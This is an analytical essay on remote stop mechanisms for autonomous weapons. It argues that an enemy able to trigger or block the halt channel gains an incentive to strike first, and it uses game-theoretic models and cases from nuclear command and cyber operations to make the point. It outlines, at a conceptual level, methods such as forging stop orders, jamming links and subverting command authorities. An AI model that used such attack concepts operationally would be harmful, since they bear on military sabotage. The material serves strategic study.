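# Disabling an enemy's forces at the start of a war: vulnerable stop mechanisms and the incentive to strike first

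## What a stop mechanism is and how an enemy could use it

Armed forces that run on software need a way to stop their own weapons. A *stop mechanism* is any built-in way for an owner to halt, recall, disarm or destroy weapons after activating them. The *halt channel* consists of the people, codes, links and receivers that carry the stop order to the weapons. An enemy who takes control of that channel, or breaks it at the right moment, may be able to stop the weapons when their owner most needs them.

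In an invented case, an island state guards its coast mostly with missile batteries, patrol drones and uncrewed boats that pick their own targets once an officer has activated them. The government worries about software faults and mistaken engagements, so it has insisted that one headquarters be able to halt the whole force. During a crisis with a larger neighbour, the neighbour's intelligence service believes that it can trigger the halt and that the island's engineers would need some hours to undo it. A landing would probably fail against the working force but might succeed during those hours. If the neighbour waits, the island may find and fix the flaw, or may attack first. The island's generals can follow the same reasoning, and some may start to wish that the force had no stop mechanism.

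Strategists call the gain the neighbour expects from attacking first, instead of being attacked first, its *first-strike incentive*. *Crisis stability* is a condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by attacking first, and the island has lost it because of a safety feature. *Preemption* means attacking because the other side's attack seems imminent. A *preventive war* is one that a state starts when no attack is imminent, because it expects to be weaker in some years and would rather fight now. A vulnerable halt channel matters mostly for preemption, since a few hours of paralysis help only a side that is ready to move, but a state that expected to lose its access to the channel might also have a preventive motive.

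The neighbour would be conducting a *counterforce* operation, which targets an opponent's weapons and command system and leaves its cities and economy alone. It would also be acting *left of launch*, which means acting against a missile or its command system before anyone fires the missile, by cyber, electronic or physical means. The phrase comes from a timeline on which events before the launch lie to its left.

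### The parts of a halt channel

A stop mechanism needs an authority, the person or office entitled to give the stop order. The order travels over a radio, satellite or cable link, with a code that shows it is genuine. A receiver on the weapon checks the code and carries out the order. The designer also has to decide what the weapon does when no signal arrives over the link.

Some weapons can be stopped by hand. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* (2015) recalls that in 2003 an American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots. The crew had physical access to the system and could disable it before it shot down any more. An enemy cannot jam a physical switch from a distance, but operators cannot reach one on a drone far out at sea. Weapons out of reach can have software "kill switches", but the article points out that these help only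 while the communications link works and the weapon still responds to software commands.

The importance of the halt channel depends on how closely people supervise the weapon. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, distinguishes three arrangements. A semi-autonomous weapon performs a task and then waits for a human to approve the next one ("human in the loop"). A supervised autonomous weapon carries on unless a human intervenes ("on the loop"). A fully autonomous weapon carries on when no human can watch it and intervene in time ("out of the loop"). Scharre measures the danger by the damage a weapon could do between when it starts to fail and when a human can correct it. In the worst case, the weapon keeps firing at the wrong targets until its magazine is empty. A stop mechanism shortens the time before a human can correct the weapon, which is the only reason to have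 one, but a strong one.

The rule for what a weapon does when it loses contact gets less attention than the codes and probably matters as much. The weapon could carry on, hold its fire, fly home or destroy itself. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Vignard (2017) considers a weapon that loiters for a long time with little communication. The longer it stays out, the more time an adversary has to find a flaw in it. Vignard asks whether an owner who learned of the flaw first could still repair the weapon remotely, recall it or at least put it into a fail-safe shutdown. Weapons will often lose contact in a serious war. An article in War on the Rocks describes the American military as preparing for combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, and according to Human Rights Watch (2023),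 the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons lists degraded communications among the possible causes of failure.

### Three ways to turn it against its owner

An enemy can forge the stop order. He sends an order that the receiver accepts as genuine, or gets the weapon's software to behave as if one had arrived. For this he needs either the code or an *exploit*, a hidden way into the system that he can use to stop or degrade it. Vignard notes that such openings can be deliberate, as when someone in the supply chain inserts a backdoor, or can be plain mistakes in the code, and that the risk grows when armed forces build commercial components into weapons and add the security afterwards. A review of American weapons in 2014 gives some idea of how common the openings are: she reports that Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's director of operational testing, found nearly all the tested systems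 significantly vulnerable to cyberattack. (That is a finding about weapons in general. It does not show that anyone could have triggered a stop function.)

Forging a halt order becomes worth starting a war over when one flaw lets the enemy stop many weapons at once. Vignard and Scharre both point out that weapons of the same type usually share software, so they also share its flaws. Varying the software would limit the damage, but Vignard adds that it makes the systems harder to operate together. Having a single halt order for the whole force also encourages militaries to make their systems more alike, since every weapon has to be able to process the order.

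If a weapon is designed to halt when it loses contact, an enemy can stop it without any code by jamming the radio, disabling the relay satellite or bombing the transmitter. Better encryption does not prevent this. The method works especially well against weapons that depend on a human at the far end of a radio link. A drone that needs approval before each shot cannot shoot once the approvals stop arriving. Defense One gives bad radio links as one reason governments might want autonomous weapons. The owner can protect himself by programming the weapons to keep operating without contact, but then he cannot stop them while someone is jamming the link, which may be when a mistaken engagement would do the most harm.

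The enemy can also capture or corrupt the authority that issues the stop order, for example by seizing the headquarters, bribing an officer or breaking into the command's computers. The weapons then receive a genuine order with the correct code over a sound link, and they obey as designed. More autonomy in the weapons makes this easier in one respect. To take over a remotely piloted aircraft, an intruder has to replicate its controls. Defense One argues that with an autonomous aircraft he would only need to alter the higher-level guidance, and the aircraft would do the rest.

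An enemy might also deceive a loyal commander. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, stresses that cyber weapons can feed false information to decision-makers. His example is Stuxnet, a virus reportedly developed by the United States and Israel, which destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while the monitoring equipment showed operators reassuring readings. Vignard describes a scenario even closer to the present problem, in which an adversary subverts an autonomous weapon so that it attacks civilians or its own side. The owner loses trust in the whole class of weapons and grounds it while investigators work out whether the cause was a malfunction, a human error or an attack. The enemy has given the owner a good reason to use the halt channel without tampering with it, and engineering offers little protection against that.

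### Disabling compared with destroying

Bombing a missile battery leaves a wreck that both sides can see, while a battery that has only been disabled may be working again within hours. Acton, writing about attacks on nuclear command systems, distinguishes a hypothetical "kill switch", which would permanently shut down an adversary's command system, from a "pause button", which would delay the use of its weapons. He thinks the kill switch is fanciful because a state with enough time could find analogue or even non-electronic ways to use its forces. He expects real cyber weapons to fall short even of a good pause button, since nuclear states probably run several command systems and an attack would not work equally well on all of them.

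A pause can still help an attacker who acts during it. Acton observes that it would give the attacker time for counterforce strikes and make any retaliation less coherent. In the island case, the halt would help the neighbour little unless the landing force were already at sea. Disabling is therefore mostly a way to open an attack, and the preparations for the rest of that attack may be visible even when the exploit is not. The comparison with nuclear forces may also understate the effect on automated weapons, because a missile crew can try another radio or procedure, while an uncrewed boat has nobody aboard to do so.

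Neither side knows how long the pause will last. The attacker has to tailor this kind of malware to its target and usually cannot test it, because, as Acton explains, revealing it would let the adversary clean its networks and fix the flaw. The attacker can run simulations, but they are only as good as its intelligence about the target. It may also be unable to tell afterwards whether the attack worked, since a drone that cannot take off looks much like one waiting for orders.

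The attacker has to hide the exploit until he uses it, and he may lose it at any time. Vignard describes "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws unknown to the developer, as hidden inside a system until someone triggers them without warning, and as worthless once anyone announces, discovers or uses them. She cites estimates that such flaws last ten months on average before someone finds and patches them, though the Heartbleed bug lasted nearly two and a half years. These figures come from ordinary computer systems, and flaws in a closely watched military network could last for more or less time. By contrast, the owner of a system notices jamming quickly, and it lasts about as long as the jammer does.

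Concealment also unsettles the side that fears an attack, because it might not learn that someone had disabled its weapons until it tried to use them. Acton argues that a state that thinks it would probably miss a cyberattack in progress can rationally suspect one without any sign of it, and may read an ordinary breakdown as sabotage. A false warning of incoming missiles is resolved when no missiles arrive, but no comparable event clears up a suspicion about hidden malware. Island officers who found half their drones unresponsive in the middle of the crisis would not know whether a bad software update was to blame or the war had started.

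### The always/never dilemma

The wish to do without a stop mechanism is part of an older problem, which the American political scientist Peter Feaver called the "always/never" dilemma. As an article in War on the Rocks summarises it, nuclear weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it, and never otherwise. Scott Sagan, in a passage reproduced under the title *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, says that political authorities have in effect asked the American nuclear commands to do the impossible. The two demands conflict because almost every lock, code or extra approval that prevents a wrongful launch can also fail, or an enemy can make it fail, when the order is real.

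*Permissive action links*, electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, show how hacking worsens the conflict. Acton warns that states might remove them for fear that an enemy could hack them and block an authorised launch, though he names no state that has done so. This is the closest parallel in the nuclear literature to the island generals' wish, because in both cases the owner would give up a safeguard for fear that an enemy might get control of it.

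The other familiar response is *predelegation*, in which leaders authorize lower commanders in advance to use weapons if contact is lost. This protects the "always" but weakens the "never". Acton points out that a commander might mistake a local communications failure for an attack, or use weapons in circumstances the leaders had not allowed. Giles David Arceneaux of the University of Colorado argues that delegating early in a crisis creates conditions that endanger strategic stability, by which he means the ability to get through a crisis without escalating to nuclear use. A weapon that keeps operating when it loses its link is similar to predelegation, except that the authority to continue is given to a machine instead of a commander.

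Automated weapons extend the dilemma beyond launch. For a nuclear missile, the "never" requirement has to be met before launch, because American missiles carry no command destruct (a radio-triggered charge or signal that destroys a missile in flight). Carnegie Endowment (2019) calls a presidential launch "unrecallable". A drone that searches for targets all day can go wrong at any hour. Its owner wants it to fight when ordered, leave everything else alone, and stop when told, but the longer it listens for a stop order, the longer it might receive a false one.

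### How much of this is hypothetical

No public source describes a state that fields a fully automated force with one central halt channel, or a war that began because someone could trigger such a channel. In 2015, however, Defense One counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems, such as Patriot and the naval system Aegis, that have autonomous modes under human supervision. Drones have since become central to the war in Ukraine. *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives one estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties, but that figure does not show how many of the drones chose their own targets.

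The United States is moving towards larger automated forces. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a plan to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under a single four-star headquarters, with an initial capability by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) said in October that the command "remains a concept". Building up drone forces under one headquarters would not mean that one switch could stop them all. American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, says that future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", but a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own, according to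 a report NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon's directive, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, calls for a weapon that cannot keep within its operator's limits to break off the engagement or obtain further input.

The argument therefore relies on analogy. Most of the evidence comes from missiles, military communications, and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the network through which leaders receive warning and order nuclear use. Formal models and wargames address whether a chance to disable the other side makes players attack sooner. The design history of American missiles includes a decision about whether to build in a way to stop them after launch. Reported operations against missile programmes and in the first hours of recent wars offer evidence on whether disabling attacks work.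 *Introduction: Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), which opens a journal roundtable, notes that the American government has acknowledged using cyber capabilities against Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025 and against Venezuela in January 2026. The rules and practice for automated weapons are the closest analogy.

Nuclear forces are an imperfect analogy for drone fleets. Nuclear command networks are probably among the best protected anywhere, with redundant channels and people at every step, and a large fleet of cheap drones built from commercial parts is likely to be easier to get into. Misjudging how long the forces will stay disabled is also less dangerous with drones. A state that disables an opponent's drone fleet for six hours and gets the time wrong may lose only a landing force, whereas with nuclear forces it would risk its cities. That smaller risk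 could make leaders more willing to rely on an exploit they have never been able to test.

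## Why a vulnerable stop mechanism rewards the side that strikes first

The island's neighbour may not want a war. It may be considering an attack only because the island might attack, and the island might attack only because its generals have guessed this. The American economist Thomas Schelling analysed this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND Corporation paper that he reprinted as a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, a householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

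### What an exploit does to the fear of attack

A simplified version of Schelling's model can show the effect of an exploit. Suppose peace is worth 0 to a state, striking first is worth F, and being struck first is worth S. F and S are both negative, since war is worse than peace, and S is the lower of the two. Let q be the state's estimate of the probability that the enemy will attack. If the state holds back, its expected payoff is qS, because it gets S with probability q and 0 otherwise. If it strikes, it gets F whatever the enemy was planning. It therefore strikes when F > qS, or q > F/S, since S is negative.

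Suppose that F = −50 and S = −60. (These numbers, like the others below, are illustrative. Nobody has measured the real ones.) War is terrible either way and going first helps only a little, so the state strikes only if it puts the chance of an enemy attack above 0.83. Now give each side a usable exploit against the other's halt channel. Striking first becomes less harmful to the attacker, because many of the enemy's weapons stand idle, and being struck first becomes more harmful. With F = −20 and S = −90, the threshold falls to 0.22. A government that would have held back at a 75 percent chance of attack now strikes when it puts the chance at just over 22 percent, even though it is no more aggressive than before and still prefers peace to war, whoever strikes first.

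The simplification favors the attacker by assuming he always strikes before the enemy does. If the enemy was also about to strike, the two attacks might cross. Suppose crossed attacks are worth −55 to each side. The threshold is then 0.91 without the exploits and 0.36 with them. The attacker needs stronger grounds in both cases, but the exploits still cut the threshold by more than half.

Long crises make this worse. In one version of Schelling's game, the players take turns, and on each turn there is a small chance that a player attacks even though he should not. A player deciding whether to strike considers the chance that the enemy will do this on any of his remaining turns. If the chance is 2% a day, it adds up to about 23% over a crisis that both sides expect to last 13 days, which is just over the threshold with the exploits. Without them, both sides would have to expect the crisis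 to last 89 days before either had reason to strike. A state that is going to strike does best to do it at once, since every day of waiting gives the enemy another chance to go first.

### Does fear feed on itself?

Schelling asked whether each side's fear of the other's fear could multiply a small risk of war into a large one. In his basic model, it can't. Peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and simultaneous attacks 0. Each player has a known probability of attacking when he should not, which may represent irrationality, a hidden taste for war or an accident that launches the force. If this probability is below 0.5 for both players, both hold back despite their worries about each other. If it is above 0.5 for either player, his opponent attacks in self-defence, and he attacks because he expects this.

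On this model, a vulnerable halt channel lowers the threshold for attacking, but it changes a side's decision only if that side's estimate crosses the lowered threshold. A force could therefore have such a channel for years without making anyone more likely to attack, until some other event, such as a collision at sea or a coup, pushed one side's estimate past that threshold.

Schelling's model produces the spiral he was looking for once he adds an imperfect warning system. A state that responds on thin evidence will sometimes mistake a seagull for a bomber, but waiting for better evidence risks missing a real attack. As the danger of surprise attack grows, a rational state usually accepts more false alarms. That makes it more dangerous to its enemy, which then accepts more false alarms too. A vulnerable halt channel pushes both sides this way by making a surprise attack more damaging. It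 probably also makes warnings less reliable, because the earliest sign of an attack might be a few unresponsive drones, and drones stop responding for many ordinary reasons.

Schelling's basic model also assumes that each player can see how likely the other is to attack without good reason. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, a survey of formal models, drop that assumption. In their version, each side suffers some loss from attacking, beyond the damage of the war, and only that side knows how large the loss is. There is a small chance that a given side is a real aggressor who will attack regardless. Governments with a small loss attack for fear of the aggressor, those with a somewhat larger loss attack for fear of the first group, and so on. If the losses are spread out enough, and even the largest is smaller than the advantage of going first, every type of government attacks.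 This can happen even when real aggressors are extremely rare.

An exploit would matter because it affects the condition about the highest cost. A government whose cost of attacking exceeds the advantage of going first will not attack, even if it is certain the enemy will. The cascade stops if enough such governments might exist. An exploit increases the advantage of going first, and a large enough increase would leave no such governments.

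Some scholars doubt that this spiral would occur. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, finds it far-fetched that two governments could fail to talk their way out if both prefer peace and would attack only if they expected an attack. He also cites Robert Powell's argument that rational adversaries would not develop this reciprocal fear. In Baliga and Sjöström's models, talking and visibly declining to mobilise can both help, but in general neither eliminates the spiral without a binding treaty. These models assume that governments are unsure about each other's motives, which seems more realistic for a crisis.

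### When no bargain can hold

In Fearon's own account, war can start without a spiral, or even any uncertainty. Two states, A and B, dispute something divisible worth 1 in total, such as a stretch of sea. War would do damage worth a to A and b to B. Since fighting wastes a + b, there is always some division that both would prefer to war. But nobody can enforce that division, so it will last only if neither side has a reason to launch a surprise attack.

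Let p₁ be A's chance of winning if A attacks first, and p₂ its chance if B attacks first. By attacking, A can expect p₁ − a, so it keeps the peace only if its share is at least that large. B wins with probability 1 − p₂ if it attacks first, and so can expect 1 − p₂ − b. It therefore keeps the peace only if A's share is no more than p₂ + b. A stable division has to lie between p₁ − a and p₂ + b, and there is room for one only if

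p₁ − p₂ ≤ a + b.

A peaceful division is stable only if striking first, rather than second, raises a state's chance of winning by no more than the two sides' combined costs of war. If the gain is larger, the two sides could still agree on a division that both preferred to war, but each would be tempted to break it.

Let r be the reliability of the exploits, from 0 if they never work to 1 if they always do. Suppose the gain from going first is 0.2 + 0.4r and the combined costs of war are 0.3. A peaceful bargain exists without an exploit, when the gain is 0.2, but disappears once r is greater than 0.25. Suppose also that the two sides bear equal costs and that, without an exploit, A wins with probability 0.6 if it goes first and 0.4 if it goes second. Any division giving A between 0.45 and 0.55 is then stable. At r = 0.25, only an equal split is stable. At r = 0.5, each side needs at least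 0.55, which adds up to more than the 1 they have to share. In this example, an exploit that works only half the time is twice as reliable as it needs to be to make peace unstable.

Fearon separates the odds of winning from the costs of fighting and the spread of possible outcomes. If going first only lowers the attacker's costs, the range of stable bargains shrinks but this commitment problem doesn't arise. If new technology only makes total victory and total defeat more likely, states that care mostly about survival may become more cautious. A halt that left a coast undefended would improve the attacker's odds of winning, which is the condition for the commitment problem. But an untested exploit would also widen the range of outcomes for the attacker, since the landing force might meet a working defence, and a cautious government would give that risk some weight.

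Fearon himself doubts that first-strike advantages often remove every stable bargain. European leaders in July 1914 apparently held extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, but even then he doesn't find them reasoning that someone was bound to attack however the diplomatic issues were settled. That reasoning would have been odd, he points out, because they had been living at peace with the same weapons. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly narrow the range of bargains, which makes other problems, such as bluffing or an issue that is hard to divide, more likely to end in war.

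That seems right for the halt channel too, with one qualification. Railways and mobilisation plans took time to develop, whereas an intelligence service can gain access to an enemy's system in an afternoon. If one state got into another's halt channel last week, the peace between them last month is weaker evidence that a stable bargain exists. Powell (2006) treats first-strike advantages as one of several problems in which large, rapid shifts in power lead to a breakdown in bargaining, and a working exploit would be an extremely rapid shift.

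### How long the halt lasts

A halt does not itself destroy any units, so the damage from an exploit that reliably triggers one still depends on how quickly the owner's engineers can undo it. Suppose the halt stops 1,000 units and the attacker can destroy 100 of them an hour. The owner loses 200 units if the engineers take two hours and 800 if they take eight.

These figures assume that the attacker begins destroying units as soon as they stop. If his aircraft need three hours to arrive, the two-hour halt gains him nothing and the eight-hour halt lets him destroy 500 units. A halt is therefore worth most when forces waiting nearby can begin a physical attack at once. The most dangerous time is a crisis in which both sides have already moved their forces forward for other reasons, because neither then needs to make any more preparations that would look suspicious.

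Whether enough units survive matters more than how many are destroyed. Schelling makes this point about limits on nuclear missiles, where a state has to ask whether enough missiles would survive the enemy's first strike to retaliate adequately. If the island needs 500 units to defeat a landing, a four-hour halt leaves it 600 and the landing fails. A six-hour halt leaves it 400, which is too few. An attacker who is unsure whether the halt will last four hours or six doesn't know whether he has an advantage at all. The r in Fearon's condition should therefore stand for the chance that the halt both works and lasts long enough, which will be lower, perhaps much lower, than the chance that it works.

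### One side's weapons or both

So far each side has been able to halt the other's weapons. Suppose instead that only A can halt B's. A still loses 60 if B strikes first, but now loses only 20 if it strikes first itself. B still loses 50 if it strikes first, but loses 90 if A does. In the bargaining example, A's exploit raises its chance of winning when it attacks and has no effect when B attacks, so the gain from striking first is 0.2 + 0.2r. The table summarizes the results.

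| Who can halt whom | A strikes if it puts the chance of attack above | B strikes if it puts the chance of attack above | No stable bargain if reliability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.83 | 0.83 | a bargain always exists |
| Only A can halt B | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Each can halt the other | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Mutual vulnerability is the worst case on every measure. The less obvious result is in the middle row, where B is readier to attack than it was, even though it has no exploit and has gained nothing. Believing that the neighbour can halt their forces is enough to make the island's generals want to strike first, even if they can't halt the neighbour's.

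Even when a one-sided vulnerability leaves a peaceful settlement possible, it changes the terms. If A's exploit has a reliability of 0.25, A will accept no less than 0.50 of the disputed sea, compared with 0.45 without the exploit. B can still avoid war by conceding more of the sea. If such a weakness matters at all, it may lead to concessions more often than to war. The vulnerable state can only concede for this reason if it knows about the weakness.

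Schelling concludes from his model that a state can benefit from visibly reducing its own capacity for surprise. He compares the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one of them can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. In the table's case where each side can halt the other, suppose A gives up its exploit. B now has less to fear from waiting, so the threshold at which it attacks rises from 0.22 to 0.33, and an attack on A becomes less likely. This works only if B can see that the exploit is gone, which is hard to show because the exploit is hidden code.

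### How this differs from the argument about speed

The better-known argument that autonomous weapons make crises dangerous is about their speed. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, imagine two swarms near each other during a severe crisis. The control software has a fraction of a second to respond to signs of an attack, and it may fire back because it would otherwise lose the swarm. Sun glare or a malfunction could trigger this response. The two sides will not train together, so nobody can test beforehand how their swarms will interact. During the Cold War false alarms, people had time to check and found no attack. Altmann and Sauer fear that the race for speed will leave no time for such checks.

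Altmann and Sauer also describe a reason for deliberate attack. Swarms keep soldiers out of danger, can be cheap, and are hard to defend against when they come from many directions, so the side that attacks first has an advantage. This is closer to the problem of the halt channel, but the advantage depends on what the attacker's weapons can do, whereas the incentive to trigger a halt comes from a weakness in the victim's weapons. Altmann and Sauer say that their escalatory mechanisms would not operate against an adversary without autonomous weapons. An exploit against a halt channel could reward even an attacker with only ordinary crewed ships.

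The two arguments also call for opposite designs. One of Altmann and Sauer's examples is the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, in which high-speed trading played an essential part and circuit breakers suspended trading before the damage spread. If speed is the danger, a weapon needs something like a circuit breaker, and a stop mechanism is the obvious candidate. But the stock exchange's circuit breaker is controlled by an authority over all the traders, while in a crisis between states each side has its own stop mechanism and a reason to trigger the other's. Altmann and Sauer note that doing without a communications link could better protect weapons against disruption or hijacking. The owner would then be unable to call them back.

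In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, Leys (2018) cites Michal Klincewicz's argument that weapons able to pick out the right targets in a chaotic battle will need software so complex that it will contain flaws a hacker can use. In one of Leys's hypothetical scenarios, the United States sends a few autonomous submersibles to sink Chinese warships. Both sides then destroy much of each other's communications. Two weeks later a ceasefire begins, but one of the submersibles, which has received no word of it, sinks a Chinese cruiser. The Americans have to admit that they can't call the others off until they restore their satellites, and China breaks off the talks. The scenario illustrates the trade-off the island's generals would face in removing their stop mechanism. They would reduce the reward for attacking them, but they would also make a war harder to end.

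Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), is more doubtful about the speed argument, at least for nuclear forces. He accepts that fear of losing a fast conventional war could push states towards firing on warning or predelegating authority. But he notes that armed forces want weapons that work and want to keep control of them, so they have reasons not to hand dangerous decisions to untested software. Faster detection might even give leaders more time to think. He thinks there isn't enough evidence to settle the matter, and that the outcome depends mostly on how confident nuclear states are that they could retaliate after an attack. The more confident they are, the less they need to take risks with automation.

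Horowitz's point about testing is less reassuring for halt channels. He distinguishes a system that works well unless someone hacks it from an algorithm that may fail because of poor training data or misuse. Careful trials should catch many failures of the second kind. But a halt channel with a hidden flaw would stop the weapons correctly in every trial, and the better it performed, the more its owner would rely on it. His point about confidence in surviving forces applies directly to halt channels, because that confidence determines how much an attacker could gain from a halt.

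### Where the argument fails

The argument is weak when the halted weapons are only a small part of the defence. Suppose that both sides in Fearon's example have exploits, and that each exploit reaches only a share of the opposing force, with its effect reduced in proportion. If that share is half, a stable bargain exists until the exploits' reliability passes 0.5. If it is less than a quarter, a stable bargain exists even when the exploits are perfectly reliable. The island was deliberately chosen as a bad case, and a country with plenty of crewed ships and artillery is in a much better position. However, those crews may depend on drones to find their targets, and a government that buys automated weapons so that it needs fewer people will have fewer crews to fall back on.

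Nuclear retaliation can outweigh nearly any benefit from a halt. If striking first carries a 5% chance of a nuclear reply that would lower the attacker's payoff by 1,000, the value of F in the earlier example falls from −20 to −70. With S still at −90, the threshold rises from 0.22 back to 0.78. The attacker may hope that a limited operation that begins with a bloodless halt will not bring a nuclear reply. That hope might be better founded if the target is a small island than if it is a capital city. Altmann and Sauer also suggest that swarms might threaten nuclear delivery systems and command networks, and that this possibility alone would make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous, even if the attacker had little confidence in such a strike. If the weapons that a halt stops are guarding nuclear forces, the deterrent depends partly on the security of the halt channel.

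Allies similarly raise the attacker's costs. If the prospect of fighting the island's allies adds 0.2 to the combined costs of war, the bargain in the mutual case holds until the exploits' reliability exceeds 0.75. But allies take time to arrive, and the attacker plans to finish within hours. Allies who bought the same weapons may share the flaw.

An objection that is harder to answer is that the exploit might be just as useful in defence. If the neighbour can halt the island's force whenever it likes, it could wait until the island attacks and halt the force then, so it would have little to fear and no reason to hurry. The island would be in much the same position as Schelling's example of a burglar whose ammunition may be wet. A householder who knows this has less reason to shoot first, and Schelling expects the effect to be stabilising.

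The reply has to be that an exploit is worth more to the side that strikes first. This is plausible because the attacker can choose a moment when its own crewed forces are ready and the enemy's drones are parked together rather than spread out over the sea. Its opening strikes may also destroy the equipment the victim needs to send a false halt order in return. But whether this holds depends on the particular systems, and it could easily be false for some of them. A state that expected its access to the enemy's stop mechanism to survive an attack would have a good reason to wait. Of all the objections, this one probably most weakens the account of two frightened states that would both prefer peace.

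Finally, the victim may not know that its weapons can be stopped. It then has no extra fear of attack, so its threshold stays at 0.83, and the state with the exploit has no special reason to expect an attack from it. If q is close to zero, striking first (−20) is worse than peace (0), so a contented state with a secret exploit does not attack.

Complete ignorance is unlikely, however, since a government can have the kind of suspicion Acton described without any sign of an attack. A state that thought its enemy had even odds of having a usable exploit would put its expected loss from suffering a first strike at 75, halfway between 60 and 90. If it had no exploit of its own, its threshold for attacking would be 0.67.

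A rival's ignorance of an exploit also does nothing to restrain a state that wants something and has so far been afraid to take it. Suppose that only A has an exploit, with a reliability of 0.4. A will now fight if it is offered less than 0.53 of the disputed sea. B doesn't know about the exploit and believes that A would settle for 0.45. B offers 0.50 to be safe, and A attacks. If B had known about the exploit, it would have conceded as much as 0.55 to avoid the war.

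Fearon finds something similar in the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win and saw no need to make serious concessions over Korea and Manchuria. Japan had far better intelligence about both armies, and its chief of staff thought it had about an even chance of winning, provided it attacked immediately. The Japanese government was willing to compromise, but the Russians would not have believed it if it had simply announced its strength, and explaining how it planned to win could have spoiled the plan. This problem would be even worse for a state with an exploit, since the other side could start repairing the flaw as soon as it heard about it.

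## How secrecy and network design change the incentive

Japan in 1904 could not show Russia how it meant to win without spoiling the plan. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (working paper 2016, journal article 2017), the political scientists Gartzke and Lindsay argue that a state with a cyber exploit has the same problem in an extreme form. They doubt most alarming claims about cyberwar and think hacking mainly makes strong governments a little stronger, but they regard a crisis between nuclear powers as a rare case in which the danger may be greater than people claim.

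### The cyber commitment problem

Gartzke and Lindsay begin their argument with why nuclear threats work. Most weapons lose some of their value once an enemy learns about them and can prepare. Nuclear missiles lose very little, since a single one that gets through can destroy a capital city whatever the defender knew beforehand. Nuclear states can therefore show what they have. The Soviet Union, which was secretive about nearly everything else, paraded its missiles through Red Square in front of foreign attachés and let satellites observe its bases. Both superpowers could form roughly the same picture of what a war would do to them, and Gartzke and Lindsay think this, along with fear, helped keep the peace.

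An exploit loses its value when its holder reveals it. Suppose the island's neighbour wants to use its access to the halt channel as a threat. If it only hints that it can deal with the island's drones, the island has little reason to believe it, because any government could make that claim. If it gives enough detail to convince the island's engineers, they can use that detail to find the flaw. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the *cyber commitment problem*. They point out that Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but a patch could protect its targets within weeks of its discovery. They allow for exceptions, such as an implant buried in hardware that the victim cannot replace in time, but in general an exploit is much more useful for winning a war than for deterring one.

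This matters most when two states are each trying to make the other yield, which strategists often model as the game of Chicken. Suppose that if one state stands firm and the other yields, the first gains 10 and the second loses 10. If both yield, nothing changes. If both stand firm, they fight and each loses 100. A state should then stand firm only if it thinks the chance that the other will stand firm is below 10%.

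If state A has a secret exploit that would cut its losses in a war to 5, it prefers fighting to yielding, so it stands firm whatever B does. B still believes that A would lose 100, and if B is confident that A will back down, it stands firm as well. B would have yielded if it had known, but A could not reveal the exploit without losing it. *A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, a paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, develops a similar formal game in which one or both players may have a left-of-launch cyber capability.

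Allies make the misjudgement worse. A country that relies on B's protection may take risks it would avoid if it knew about the weakness in B's defences. A's own allies, who don't know about the exploit either, may wonder why A has become so reckless.

If B finds the intrusion but cannot repair the damage in time, it learns that it is weaker than it thought and may make concessions, though it could go back on them once it has fixed the vulnerability. B might also panic and use its weapons while it still can. If B does repair the damage, the military balance returns to what it was, but B has learned something about A's intentions and will probably trust it less. Gartzke and Lindsay consider an undetected intrusion the most dangerous, especially between a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea. The strong state has the skill to break in, and the weak one may risk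 war relying on weapons that no longer work.

The argument applies only partly to automated weapons. States never had a very clear shared picture of their conventional forces, so a secret exploit would add to existing uncertainty, whereas in the nuclear case it would undermine a shared picture that was unusually clear. But the misjudgement could still be large. An island that refuses the neighbour's terms because it trusts its drones may be relying on a force that will do nothing for the first six hours.

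### Pressure to use an exploit before it expires

A Cold War programme called Canopy Wing shows why someone holding such a capability might want to use it quickly. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents, allegedly from a NATO source, describing American plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack and to use computer-simulated voices to send false commands to Soviet aircraft and submarines. The documents, as Gartzke and Lindsay reproduce them, do not specify whether any of these commands were orders to stop. The details remain sketchy, but Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that anyone would have seriously planned to disable the Soviet command system without also destroying the nuclear forces behind it. Otherwise, Soviet commanders would have recovered, expected an attack and changed the arrangements that the operation depended on. The United States would have had only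 one chance, and so a strong incentive to use everything at once.

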